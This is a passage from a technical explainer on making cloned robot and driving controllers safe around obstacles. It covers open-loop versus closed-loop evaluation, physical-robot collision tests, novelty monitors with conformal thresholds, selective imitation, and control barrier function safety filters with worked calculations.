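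The success rate also counts both collisions and timeouts as failures. Codevilla and colleagues compared two CILRS networks trained identically except for the random seed. One hit other vehicles more often, while the other completed more runs but also timed out more often because it tended to stop when there was no hazard. The two networks would need different fixes.

Later driving systems perform better, though mostly on different tests. Bench2Drive has 220 routes of about 150 m, each with one hazard. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports a 72% success rate on Bench2Drive for its best system, but notes that the routes include towns used in training.

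### Why regression error cannot replace a run

New recordings from an expert that avoids the disc are more informative than held-out runs from the empty floor, but they can't replace a closed-loop run. Suppose the expert passes on the right with 10 cm to spare, and two networks copy its commands except for a constant sideways error of 0.1 m/s, to the right in one and to the left in the other. Both have a mean squared error of 0.01. If nothing corrects the error, each network is about 20 cm off the expert's path when it draws level with the disc, after about two seconds. The network that drifts right passes with 30 cm to spare, and the one that drifts left hits the disc.

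Real driving networks have the same problem. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) showed that two models with identical prediction error could differ dramatically in how well they drove.

AD-MLP is a more extreme case. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) built this small network to question nuScenes, a popular benchmark made from recordings of people driving in Boston and Singapore. The network had to predict the car's path over the next three seconds. The evaluation was *open-loop*, meaning the network's output never moved the car, so every input came from the human's drive.

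AD-MLP had 21 inputs, two hidden layers of 512 ReLU units and 18 outputs. Its inputs were the car's recent positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and an instruction to turn left, turn right or go straight. It received no camera images or laser scans. Its average error was 0.29 m, compared with 0.37 m for VAD and 1.03 m for UniAD, two planners that used cameras.

The inputs help explain this result. When a human driver starts to brake for a pedestrian, the car is already decelerating and will probably keep slowing down, so a network that receives the deceleration as an input can predict the braking without detecting the pedestrian. In closed loop, no human would start the braking. The instruction also contained information about the future, because Zhai and colleagues derived it from how far the human had moved to the side three seconds later.

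The benchmark's collision measure was also open-loop, as it checked whether the predicted path overlapped the recorded position of another road user. AD-MLP's rate was 0.19% and VAD's was 0.14%, a difference of only two or three samples out of 4,819. The measure was also crude. With map cells of 0.5 m, it counted about 2% of the human drivers' own paths as collisions, although none of the drivers had hit anything. Zhai and colleagues described AD-MLP as an impractical toy and presented it as a criticism of the benchmark.

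Part of the problem was that most of the driving was easy. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) found that 73.9% of the nuScenes data was driving straight ahead. They removed the past positions from AD-MLP's inputs and still got an average error of 0.35 m. Replacing VAD's camera images with blank ones barely affected its planning score, although it could no longer detect anything. Checking whether paths crossed the edge of the road revealed more. The network without cameras crossed it in 2.93% of cases, compared with 1.59% for the best version of UniAD.

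AD-MLP later did badly in closed-loop tests. It completed none of the routes on Bench2Drive and succeeded in 1% of runs on *DriveE2E* (2025), which recreates 800 traffic scenes from real intersections in a simulator. Both tests used versions of AD-MLP trained on other data, and on DriveE2E its open-loop error was also poor, at 8.36 m. Harder test scenes can therefore make open-loop error more useful for detecting a very bad controller. Open-loop error is still unreliable for ranking better controllers, since VAD had a lower error than UniAD on DriveE2E but succeeded in 35% of runs, compared with 47% for UniAD.

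Wang and colleagues found no significant correlation between distance error and closed-loop score across seven driving systems. UniAD had the lowest error but the second-lowest driving score. An open-loop score that also checked for collisions, road departures and progress predicted closed-loop score much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. Such a score could help a developer discard weak networks before running them. But it needs test scenes with obstacles, and eight systems are too few to show that it could replace closed-loop tests.

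### CARE: unfamiliar boxes and people

In *CARE*, Kim, Sim and colleagues (2025) ran a nearly paired test on physical robots. They used NoMaD and ViNT, two pretrained models that take camera images and a picture of the next place to reach, and output a short path. They gave the models a series of pictures showing the route, a 24 m corridor. When the corridor matched the pictures, each model completed all 10 runs on a LoCoBot robot without a collision.

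The researchers then placed 15 boxes in the corridor, in ten layouts, and tested three robots. They repeated the runs with CARE, a module that adjusts the path without retraining the model. The table gives the results of ten runs for each combination.

| Robot | Model | Collisions per run | Collisions per run with CARE | Arrivals | Arrivals with CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoBot | NoMaD | 0.7 | 0.0 | 50% | 90% |
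| LoCoBot | ViNT | 0.4 | 0.0 | 50% | 80% |
| TurtleBot4 | NoMaD | 0.7 | 0.3 | 20% | 50% |
| TurtleBot4 | ViNT | 0.2 | 0.1 | 70% | 100% |
| RoboMaster | NoMaD | 0.8 | 0.1 | 30% | 80% |
| RoboMaster | ViNT | 1.0 | 0.2 | 50% | 80% |

On LoCoBot, the fall from 100% to 50% understates the effect of the boxes, because the 100% counts only runs without a collision, while the table counts an arrival even if the robot hit something first. For example, ViNT on the RoboMaster averaged one collision per run and still arrived half the time. The average collisions per run don't show how many runs had a collision, since seven collisions in ten runs could come from seven runs or from three.

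CARE estimates distances from the same camera image that the navigation model uses and converts them into a map of nearby obstacles. Each obstacle pushes the planned path away, and the push grows steeply as the distance shrinks. CARE then rotates the path by up to 45°. If the robot would have to turn by more than 30°, it stops and turns on the spot before moving on.

Collisions fell with CARE for all six combinations of robot and model. If each were equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of all six falling would be 1.6%. Runs took up to 24% longer. LoCoBot had no collisions with CARE, but ten runs per model are too few to rule out a collision rate of 26%. The other robots still had some collisions because the distance estimates were sometimes wrong or the obstacle was outside the camera's view. CARE does not guarantee safety even when the distances are correct, unlike a safety filter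 derived from a model of the robot's motion.

In a separate test without boxes, people got in LoCoBot's way. When someone appeared from the side, NoMaD collided in 8 of 10 runs and ViNT in 7. When someone overtook the robot and stopped in front of it, or walked towards it and stopped, both models collided in all 10 runs of each situation. With CARE, neither model collided in any of its 30 runs, which puts the upper limit on each model's collision rate at 9.5% for an even mix of the three situations.

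The robots' low speed probably helped. They moved at no more than 0.2 m/s, and CARE considered obstacles up to 1.0 or 1.2 m away, so a robot had at least five seconds to react to a stationary box at the edge of that range. The robot in the worked example moves at 1 m/s and would have about one second.

Kim and colleagues also let NoMaD explore a 3.5 m by 2.8 m area containing ten boxes. CARE increased the average distance LoCoBot travelled before its first collision from 2.0 m to 21.7 m. The 21.7 m average is an underestimate if any runs reached the 30 m limit. The other two robots travelled about three times as far with CARE as without it.

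A larger test suggests that some fine-tuning on similar scenes may not be enough to prevent collisions. Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned NoMaD on data from environments like their test area, which was cluttered with cardboard boxes. The goal was straight ahead and visible from the start. NoMaD still collided in 81.6% of 60 runs (95% confidence interval roughly 70% to 89%). It tended to steer away from the boxes, but not precisely enough. Their own planner, which predicts the smallest clearance along each possible path, collided in 8.3% of runs.

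### Five models in a corridor and an office

Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?*, tested five pretrained models on physical robots. Someone first drove each route to record pictures for the model to follow. The models then had to avoid whatever was already there, as the researchers added no obstacles. The table covers a 3.7 m corridor route and a 28 m loop through an office. A tracked robot with no collision avoidance of its own drove both, and each run ended at the first collision.

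| Model | Runs with a collision, corridor | Runs with a collision, office loop |
|---|---|---|
| GNM | 0 of 3 | 5 of 10 |
| ViNT | 0 of 3 | 1 of 10 |
| NoMaD | 3 of 3 | 2 of 10 |
| NaviBridger | 2 of 3 | 9 of 10 |
| CrossFormer | 3 of 3 | not tested |

Most other settings in the study also had only three runs per model. No collisions in three runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 63%. GNM's results show why this matters, since it had no collisions in the corridor but collided in half of its office runs. Even with ten runs, ViNT's single collision is compatible with a true rate of up to 39%. If ViNT and GNM had the same true rate in the office, a difference as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 14% of the time.

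Arrival was also a misleading measure in NoMaD's corridor runs. All three ended in a collision, but the robot finished 0.56 m from the goal on average. A test that checked only whether the robot got within a metre of the goal would have counted every run as a success.

Guerrier and colleagues suggest that the training data contain too few examples of obstacles and of recovery from mistakes, and that the models have no explicit way of reasoning about geometry. Both explanations are plausible, but the study did not retrain any model to test them. CARE's results support the second explanation, because adding distance estimates reduced collisions without any new demonstrations.

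### What large models show about small ones

ViNT and NoMaD differ from the network in the worked example in size, inputs and training. They have millions of parameters and learned from many hours of driving in real places where the driver had to go round obstacles. Training without any obstacles therefore can't explain their collisions.

Success on a familiar route is poor evidence that a controller will avoid obstacles. NoMaD and ViNT went from 10 of 10 clean runs to frequent collisions when boxes or people appeared, even though the obstacles were visible in their inputs and their training had included other obstacles. A small network trained on an empty floor had no examples of obstacles to learn from, so a perfect record there is no reason to expect it to avoid a disc.

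The collision rates reported for other systems do not apply to the small controller. If the network receives only its position, its rate depends entirely on where the developer puts the discs. If it also has a range sensor, it could collide more often than NoMaD or less often, because it did not learn how to use the readings when it trained on an empty floor. Small size alone does not make collisions frequent, as CeDR-Nav's results in clutter show. EmbodiSteer's robot-arm policies are closer to this controller in training because they also learned without obstacles, and they collided in more than half of their runs with obstacles.

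## Detecting unfamiliar conditions and stopping

A network trained on an empty floor has no reliable response to a low range reading, but a separate program called a *monitor* can detect that the reading is new. This novelty detection needs no examples of failure. The monitor compares each input with the training data and computes a score, which is higher for less familiar inputs. If the score exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm, and the robot stops or a person takes over. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses this rule with a threshold taken from successful runs.

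### Scoring one reading by hand

Suppose the only demonstration is the run from (−4, 0), and the range reading r (the free distance divided by 5 m) is 1 in every pair. With the disc in place, the robot reaches (−3.5, 0) after half a second, and r is about 0.2.

The simplest score is the distance to the nearest stored input, which here is (−3.5, 0, 1):

s = √(0² + 0² + (0.2 − 1)²) = 0.8

On a held-out run from (−3.95, 0), the robot passes midway between stored positions, so the score never exceeds 0.05. The low reading stands out. Dividing the range by a tiny standard deviation, as the controller does, would magnify this score, but it would also magnify harmless sensor errors.

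Another score comes from an *autoencoder*, a network that learns to reproduce its own input after passing it through a layer with few units. In this demonstration only x varies, so one unit is enough. That unit stores x, and the output layer returns (x, 0, 1). For the input (−3.5, 0, 0.2), the output is (−3.5, 0, 1), and the reconstruction error is again 0.8. With three units in that layer, the network could learn to copy all three inputs, including the 0.2, and the error would be zero.

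In the early 1990s, Pomerleau's *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* added outputs to a driving network that reproduced its 30 × 32 camera image. On a quarter-mile stretch where a one-lane road became a two-lane street, the reconstruction error rose and fell with the steering error, with a correlation of 0.92. The system drove the van more slowly when the reconstruction was poor. Pomerleau attributed the result to the small number of hidden units and the narrow training. Later autoencoders have been less dependable. In *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026), an autoencoder scored abnormal camera frames higher than normal ones in 81% of comparisons (the AUROC) on a soldering task, but in only 50%, the same as guessing, on a varied set of ten tasks.

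The monitor can also train several networks from different random starting weights and measure how much their commands differ. With a weight w on the range reading, the one-unit network is

u_x = 1 − max(0, x + 1 − w(1 − r))

Three networks with w = 0, 0.5 and 1 all match the demonstration. At x = −0.5, with an obstacle 1 m ahead, they clearly disagree, commanding 0.5, 0.9 and 1 m/s. But at x = −3.5, with the obstacle again 1 m ahead, all three command 1 m/s, so the disagreement score is zero. Larger networks with a centred range input usually disagree more because their untrained range weights differ. Weight decay shrinks those weights and so reduces the disagreement.

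Disagreement between copies of a policy has also done badly in practice. In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) trained five copies of a robot-arm policy and got an AUROC of 52.5%, because the copies tended to give the same wrong command. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared nine other scores on robot-arm tasks. One of the two best estimated how probable an input was, given the successful runs. The other used a network trained only on familiar inputs to copy the outputs of a second network with fixed random weights, and treated a poor match as a sign of novelty. Distance to the nearest cluster of training examples was less accurate.

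### Setting the threshold

The threshold should come from successful runs that played no part in training the controller or the monitor. It is best to let the network drive these runs itself, because its drift produces slightly higher scores than the expert's runs would. The developer records the highest score in each of n runs and sorts these n values. For a false-alarm rate of α, the threshold is the value at position

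⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and α = 5%, this is the 95th value. A new run under the same conditions then has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. This method is a form of *conformal prediction*. It needs at least 19 runs for a rate of 5%, and with exactly 19 the threshold is the highest score of all.

The 5% is the chance of a false alarm over a whole run. If the monitor instead had a 5% chance of a false alarm at each step, and the steps were independent, 87% of 40-step runs would have at least one. Xu and colleagues vary the threshold during the run because some stages of a task normally score higher than others.

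The calculation limits false alarms but does not measure how many obstacles the monitor detects. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the monitor then misses more obstacles or detects them later. Suppose a robot makes 200 runs a day and an obstacle blocks its path in two of them. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the monitor interrupts about ten clear runs a day, so even if it detects both obstacles, five out of six alarms are false.

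Real monitors miss some failures and flag some successful runs. For each task, Xu and colleagues averaged the share of failed runs that a monitor flagged and the share of successful runs that it didn't. The best scores were about 76% in simulation and 74% on physical robots, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers crumpled the towel a robot had to fold, or swapped a cleaning towel for one in a new colour, monitors using thresholds from the original conditions sometimes flagged nearly every run, including successful ones. Thresholds based on successful runs in the new conditions worked better, but a developer can't collect such runs for an unexpected change.

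### Harmless novelties and missing inputs

An unfamiliar input is not always dangerous. In the worked example, with a threshold of 0.05, the alarm sounds whenever the free distance falls more than 25 cm below 5 m. If someone builds a wall 1 m beyond the goal, the alarm sounds after 0.3 seconds, although the path is clear.

Rolland and colleagues added a second check to reduce such alarms. When the score is high, a vision-language model, which can answer written questions about images, compares the current picture with one from a demonstration and assesses whether the difference threatens the task. Without this check, the share of normal frames that raised no alarm on the soldering task fell by 23 percentage points when harmless novelties were counted as normal. With the check, the system detected 85.8% of failures and raised no alarm on 74.8% of the other frames. The check also dismissed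 a few real failures, and the model is slow to run.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) instead computes novelty from the controller's internal features, because changes in those features are more likely to affect its commands. This could fail if training has left the controller unresponsive to its range sensor. If weight decay has reduced the weights on the range input to zero, the features are the same with and without the disc, so the monitor raises no alarm.

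Any monitor whose only input is position has the same problem. Its scores up to contact are the same with and without the disc, so no threshold can separate the two cases. A monitor that also compares commands with movement could detect that the robot has stopped while the command is still 1 m/s, but only after the collision. To detect the disc earlier, the monitor needs a sensor that responds to the disc, even if the controller doesn't use that sensor.

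Some obstacles barely affect a robot's sensors. *Learning Safe Humanoid Navigation from Reduced Order Models* (2026) tested a walking robot in a room with thin cardboard tubes hanging at head height, which reflect very little of a laser scanner's light. Using the navigation policy alone, the robot collided in four of ten runs there and in none of ten runs with ordinary solid obstacles. When a safety filter checked the policy's commands, the robot had no collisions in either setting.

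### Selective imitation

A novelty score compares inputs, whereas *selective imitation*, the method of Goel and colleagues, tests whether the demonstrations determine the right command. For example, a candidate controller that ignores r and another that multiplies its speed by r can both match the empty-floor demonstrations. If the first drives and the second serves as a *validator*, the robot continues only while their commands agree. With the disc in place, the first reading is 0.3, so the candidates command 1 m/s and 0.3 m/s, and the robot does not start moving.

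Using every matching candidate as a validator would stop the robot far too often, because some candidate may disagree at any position between the recorded ones. The algorithm, SeqRejectron, chooses a small set of validators using unlabelled runs, recordings of the expert in the new environment without its commands. It looks for a set that, on most of these runs, would stop the robot at or before the point where the driving controller first departs from the expert. Since the expert is unknown, the set has to work for every candidate that could be the expert.

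The *dynamics*, meaning how the robot and its surroundings respond to commands, may change in any way. The theory assumes that the expert follows the same rule in both environments and, in its basic form, that this rule is one of a finite set of candidates. It then limits how often the robot stops in the training environment and how much extra cost it incurs in the new environment before stopping, compared with the expert over the same stretch.

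As with plain cloning, longer runs don't necessarily increase the number of runs needed, but that number can still be very large. With 1,000 candidates and 95% confidence, one choice of settings that limits both quantities to 10% of their maximum needs about 20,000 demonstrations and 260,000 unlabelled runs.

The experiments used far less data, only 30 demonstrations per task, and used approximations instead of the exact algorithm. When the controller stopped, the expert took over. The table shows how much of the performance gap between the plain clone and the expert this handover closed.

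| Task | New environment | Gap closed | Training-environment runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% more mass | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | Harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| BipedalWalker | Motor torque cut to 40% | 51% | 1.6% |

Choosing the validators carefully mattered only in Pendulum. In the other tasks, a random set or a simple vote among the networks did about as well. Whether the validators could disagree at all mattered more. In BipedalWalker, validators trained to disagree on the unlabelled runs closed 51% of the gap, while ordinary clones closed 16%. In an easier version of Freeway, where the expert gave the same command in every training state, ordinary clones never disagreed and the controller never stopped. The straight run in the worked example has the same weakness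 until its last metre.

A navigation developer may not have the unlabelled runs, but if they exist, they may be more useful than the theory assumes. The robot in the worked example moves at exactly the commanded velocity, so dividing the change in position between records by 0.1 seconds gives the expert's command. The developer could then train on the detours directly. Selective imitation is more useful when the commands can't be recovered from the recordings, as with dashcam video.

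The assumption of a single expert rule also excludes the position-only controller, because an expert that avoids the disc gives a different command at the same position. An extension allows different experts, but its guarantee weakens as they differ more. The theory doesn't limit how often the robot stops in the new environment, so it could stop on nearly every run.

### TAIL-Safe: can the controller still finish?

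The controller can also fail on familiar inputs, for example when small errors accumulate. Ahmed and Begum therefore built a monitor that predicts whether the controller can still complete its task, given the current state and the command it proposes. Their tasks were picking up a sweet and placing one in a bowl.

At each step, TAIL-Safe scores whether the object is in view, whether the camera image resembles the demonstrations, and whether the gripper is well placed for a grasp. A small network combines these into one number h, giving more weight to visibility during the approach and to the grasp near contact. A second network learns to predict the worst value still to come. Its training targets work backwards from the end of each recorded run:

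Q_t = min(h_t, 0.99 Q_(t+1))

The final value is 1 for success and −1 for failure. If h is 0.5 at every step before a failure, the target is −0.99 one step before the end and −0.90 ten steps before, even though nothing looks wrong at those steps.

Unlike novelty detection, learning this requires examples of failure. The researchers built a simulator from 100 photographs of the scene and ran the policy about 500 times per task, shifting objects by up to 5 cm, turning them by up to 30° and disturbing the commands. About 40% of the runs failed. On the robot, when Q is negative, the software changes the command in small steps in the direction that raises Q fastest, and halts if ten steps are not enough.

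On the physical robot, success rose from 25% to 100% on one task and from 20% to 100% on the other, with 50 runs per condition. (25% of 50 runs is 12.5, so either the percentage or the run count must be slightly wrong.) With no failures in 50 runs, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is 5.8%. In recorded data, the monitor classed 0.84% of unsafe states as safe and 1.58% of safe states as unsafe.

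These results hold only for disturbances like those in the simulator. Predictions became unreliable when objects moved further, and the simulator had predicted success for 8% of the real grasp failures. A navigation version would need simulated runs with obstacles and a score for clearance instead of grasping. It would also need an input that depends on the obstacle, because from position alone Q could learn only how often each position leads to a collision.

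### Steering back towards demonstrated states

Instead of stopping the robot, a filter can change its commands to keep it near the training data. Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, trained such a filter using only safe runs. They first cloned the demonstrations with a network that gives a probability density over commands. At each recorded state, they sampled random commands and selected those to which the clone gave a very low density. They used a learned model of the robot to predict the state each selected command would lead to, and labelled that state unfamiliar. They then trained another network to output positive values at recorded states and negative values at unfamiliar ones. This network serves as a control barrier function, which limits how quickly its output may fall towards zero as the robot moves.

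The filter was tested in a simulated 10 m by 10 m room, seen from above, with a 4 m square obstacle in the middle. The training data consisted of 5,000 two-second runs of random motion that avoided the obstacle. A controller that drove straight to its goal spent 46.7% of the time in collision or outside the room. The filter cut this to 0.28%. A second filter, which only rejected commands unlikely under the clone, cut it to 2.5% at its strictest setting but changed the commands much more. With a third, based on disagreement among learned models of the motion, the figure stayed near 43%. The first filter has no formal guarantee, because training enforces the barrier conditions only at sampled points.

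The filter avoided the obstacle because the recordings had a gap where the obstacle stood. The empty-floor recordings in the worked example have no such gap, so the filter would classify the route through the disc as familiar. It could even pull the robot back toward that route if another component began to steer around the disc.

Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, used recordings with both safe and unsafe states labelled. Their conservative barrier is trained with an extra term that lowers its value at states reached by random commands, so that unfamiliar places do not get too high a value. In one test, similar to the worked example, a point robot had to reach a goal past a fixed circular obstacle. The table gives the percentage of 500 runs that reached the goal, followed by the percentage with a collision.

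| Controller | No filter | Ordinary learned barrier | Conservative barrier | In-distribution barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone of all runs | 96.2 / 21.8 | 95.2 / 0 | 95.4 / 0 | 9.6 / 3.4 |
| Clone of safe runs only | 93.6 / 6.4 | 93.8 / 0 | 92.8 / 0 | 7.8 / 0 |

The ordinary barrier did as well as the conservative one, so the labels prevented the collisions here, not the extra caution about unfamiliar states. That caution did help when the input was an image. For the controller cloned from all runs, the ordinary barrier reduced collisions from 36% to 6% and the conservative one reduced them to zero, though each condition had only 50 runs.

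The in-distribution barrier avoided most collisions largely by keeping the robot from reaching its goal. Tabbara and Sibai explain that the training runs lay close together, so many states that the method labelled unfamiliar overlapped with recorded safe ones. All the barriers in this test used only position and learned where one fixed obstacle was, so if the obstacle were moved, they would still keep the robot away from its old location.

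### When stopping is safe

Stopping helps only if the alarm comes early enough. A robot at speed v that reacts after a time t and brakes at a rate a needs a distance of

vt + v² / (2a)

At 1 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking at 1 m/s², the robot needs 60 cm to stop. An alarm at the first reading, 1.51 m from the disc, leaves plenty of room. If the monitor waits for five high scores in a row to filter out noise, the robot travels another 40 cm, which is still acceptable here. But an alarm at r = 0.1, or 50 cm, comes too late. Ahmed and Begum report an average warning of 410 milliseconds before failure, though their appendix gives 23 milliseconds. Even with the longer warning, a robot moving at 1 m/s would have only 41 cm, which is less than it needs to stop.

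Slowing down when the score is moderately high, as Pomerleau's van did, shortens a later stop. At 0.5 m/s the same robot needs 17.5 cm to stop.

Standing still must also be safe. A wheeled robot on an empty floor can usually wait, but one that stops in a doorway may block people, and one that stops in front of an approaching vehicle may still be hit. A drone in flight cannot safely switch off its motors, and a walking robot has to keep its balance. These robots need a fallback controller, such as one that keeps them hovering or standing, and it has to work in the conditions that caused the alarm.

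Handing control to a person has similar limits. In the theory of selective imitation, either there is no penalty for anything that happens after stopping, or an expert can take over at any moment without penalty. In one version of the Space Invaders experiment, Goel and colleagues found that handing over late led to worse results than letting the clone continue.

A stopped robot also receives the same input at every step, so the alarm continues until something changes. *InFeR* (2025), a system for cloned visual navigation, first tries to move the robot out of the unfamiliar situation by backing up through states it has already passed safely or by turning left or right. It stops and requests help only after a set number of failed attempts. Backing up is safe only if nobody has stepped behind the robot. In the worked example, backing up also wouldn't get the robot to its goal, because the clone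 would drive towards the disc again and set off the same alarm.

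## Correcting unsafe commands while the robot runs

Stopping in front of the disc avoids a collision but leaves the robot short of its goal. A *safety filter* is designed to keep the robot moving. It sits between the cloned network and the motors, checks every command against the positions of nearby obstacles, and changes an unsafe command as little as possible. The network needs no retraining or new inputs, since only the filter uses the disc's position.

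### The filter formula

Let c be the centre of the disc and r its radius. The filter for a point robot starts from the function that Wong and colleagues' expert used for its obstacles:

h(p) = |p − c|² − r²

which is positive outside the disc, zero on its edge and negative inside. When the robot moves at velocity u, h changes at the rate ∇h·u. The gradient ∇h = 2(p − c) points from the disc's centre towards the robot, so h falls as the robot approaches. The filter permits only commands that satisfy

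∇h·u + αh ≥ 0

where α is a positive constant. This lets h fall quickly while it is large, more slowly as the robot gets closer, and not at all on the edge. If every command satisfies the condition, h at time t is at least h(0)e^(−αt), which never reaches zero. A robot that starts outside the disc therefore stays outside.

The function h is a *control barrier function* if, at every safe position, at least one available command satisfies the condition. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) combined such conditions with goal-reaching terms in a *quadratic program*, an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. A computer can solve this problem at every control step.

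A filter solves a simpler quadratic program: it finds the permitted command closest to the network's command u. With one disc it doesn't even need a solver. The permitted commands lie on one side of a straight line in the plane of all commands. If u is on that side, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise the closest permitted command is on the line itself, and the shortest way there is along ∇h. The new command is u + k∇h, and putting it into the condition as an equality gives

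k = −(∇h·u + αh) / |∇h|²

Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, give the same formula for a much wider class of robots.

In the worked example, suppose the robot has reached p = (−2.6, 0) and the network commands u = (1, 0). Then p − c = (−0.6, −0.1), so h = 0.37 − 0.25 = 0.12 and ∇h = (−1.2, −0.2). The command would make h fall at 1.2 per second. With α = 1 the permitted rate is only 0.12, so

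k = (1.2 − 0.12) / 1.48 = 0.73

and the new command is (0.12, −0.15). With α = 5 the permitted rate is 0.6, k is 0.41, and the command becomes (0.51, −0.08).

The filter limits the velocity towards the disc's centre to αh/|∇h|, which is 0.10 m/s for α = 1 and 0.49 m/s for α = 5. It leaves the remaining velocity, 0.16 m/s to the robot's right, unchanged. This sideways velocity arises because the disc's centre is slightly to the left of the path, and it eventually carries the robot round the disc.

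### Choosing α

On the straight approach along y = 0, the filter starts changing the command when 2|x + 2| exceeds α((x + 2)² − 0.24). With α = 1, this happens at the robot's starting point, x = −4, but the first correction only lowers its speed from 1 to 0.94 m/s. With α = 5, the robot drives at full speed until x ≈ −2.73, 24 cm before the point of contact.

The table shows the robot's drive round the disc, assuming that the expert's formula supplies the original commands and the filter runs continuously. The delay is relative to the same drive on an empty floor. The last column gives the braking that the filter requires if the robot keeps heading straight along y = 0.

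| α (per second) | Filter starts at | Delay | Smallest clearance | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x = −4 (the start) | 1.8 s | 7 cm | 0.5 m/s² |
| 2 | x = −3.2 | 1.1 s | 1 cm | 1.2 m/s² |
| 5 | x ≈ −2.73 | 0.8 s | under 1 mm | 3.6 m/s² |

A low α wastes time and changes commands that were still harmless. A high α lets the network's commands through unchanged for longer, but the robot then has to brake hard and passes so close to the disc that any error in its measured position could cause contact. Developers usually set the clearance separately from α by making the disc in the formula larger than the real one.

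### Robots that have to steer

A unicycle robot moves at velocity (v cos θ, v sin θ), so the turning rate ω doesn't appear in the condition and the filter can only limit the speed v. At (−2.6, 0) with heading θ = 0, the condition is −1.2v + 0.12α ≥ 0, which limits v to 0.1 m/s for α = 1 and 0.5 m/s for α = 5. The network's turning command passes through unchanged. If the network keeps the robot facing the goal, the robot slows down in front of the disc and never goes round it, because it can't move sideways as the point robot did.

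One common remedy is to apply the filter to a point a short distance ahead of the wheels, because turning moves that point sideways. If the point is 10 cm ahead and at (−2.6, 0), its velocity is (v, 0.1ω). For α = 5, the filtered velocity (0.51, −0.08) corresponds to driving at 0.51 m/s and turning right at about 0.8 rad/s. The robot's centre is 10 cm behind the protected point, so the filter's disc must have a radius at least 10 cm larger.

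This result also depends on how the filter measures "closest". It treats a change of 0.1 m/s in speed as equal to a change of 1 rad/s in turning rate. If it treated 1 m/s as equal to 1 rad/s, the turn would shrink to less than 0.01 rad/s and the robot would mostly brake. Xu, Che and Alrifaee (2025), in *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, penalised changes in a car's acceleration 30 times as heavily as changes in its steering rate, so that their filter would tend to steer.

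The barrier can also depend on the heading. Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues (2020) designed such a barrier for a car in *ShieldNN*. The required distance from the obstacle grows as the car turns towards it. In their experiments, this distance was 4 m when the car faced directly away and 7.7 m when it faced the obstacle. A car that is too close for its heading therefore has to turn away. Their filter, a small ReLU network, corrected only the steering angle, not the throttle.

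### When the robot stops for good

If the disc's centre is at (−2, 0), exactly on the path, ∇h has no sideways component anywhere on the line y = 0. The filter can therefore only reduce the forward speed, which falls towards zero as the robot approaches (−2.5, 0). The robot avoids a collision but never reaches the goal. The original disc also has such a stopping point, at about (−2.50, 0.12), on the far side of the disc from the goal. A robot that starts at (−4, 0.2) drives straight to it.

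According to *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026), a filter does not in general preserve a controller's ability to reach its goal. Mestres and colleagues show that the extra stopping points a filter creates are always on the edge of the obstacle, and that changing α does not move them. For a single bounded obstacle in the plane, and a controller that would reach the goal from anywhere without it, the number of these points is odd. The proof excludes borderline cases in which a point is neither clearly stable nor clearly unstable. At least one of the points is a *saddle*, which attracts the robot from some directions and lets it escape in others.

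The disc has only one stopping point, a saddle, so a small sideways push frees the point robot. Near (−2.5, 0), a sideways offset grows about fivefold every second. With an offset of only 1 mm, the robot gets round the disc in about 4.4 seconds. But other obstacles can have stable stopping points, where the robot returns after a small push. Mestres and colleagues construct a non-convex obstacle that has such stable points for every controller that would otherwise reach the goal.

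A unicycle robot with a speed-only filter gets stuck more easily than the point robot. If it keeps facing the goal, it stalls whenever the straight line to the goal crosses the disc, and a small push to the side does not free it.

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of stall in simulation in *Safe Unicycle Navigation Among Multiple Obstacles Under Bounded Disturbances*. Their controller solved a single quadratic program with a goal-reaching term and a position barrier for each obstacle, so the barriers limited the robot's speed but not its turning. Two obstacles of radius 0.6 m stood on either side of the direct path, 0.7 m apart. The controller kept an extra 0.3 m from each, which left a 10 cm passage for the robot's centre. A further margin for disturbances such as wheel slip closed this passage. In all 50 trials, the robot drove up to the gap and stalled there without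 a collision.

The researchers then added a network with two hidden layers of 64 units. Every half second, this network rotated the direction to the goal by up to 90° either way, and the controller headed for the resulting *virtual goal* instead. In all 50 trials, the robot went round both obstacles and reached the real goal, taking about 15 seconds on average. A second network, trained from a different random seed, did the same, and neither network caused a safety violation.

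The network was trained with 1,500 episodes of reinforcement learning rather than by cloning, and it was trained and tested on only this arrangement of obstacles. Singh and colleagues don't guarantee that the robot would escape from a different arrangement. But a bad virtual goal could not make the robot less safe, because the barrier constraints don't depend on the goal. A developer could add a similar network, or an ordinary path planner, to a cloned controller whose input includes the goal. A virtual goal would have no effect on the position-only network in the worked example, which always drives the robot to the origin.

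### Collisions with and without a filter

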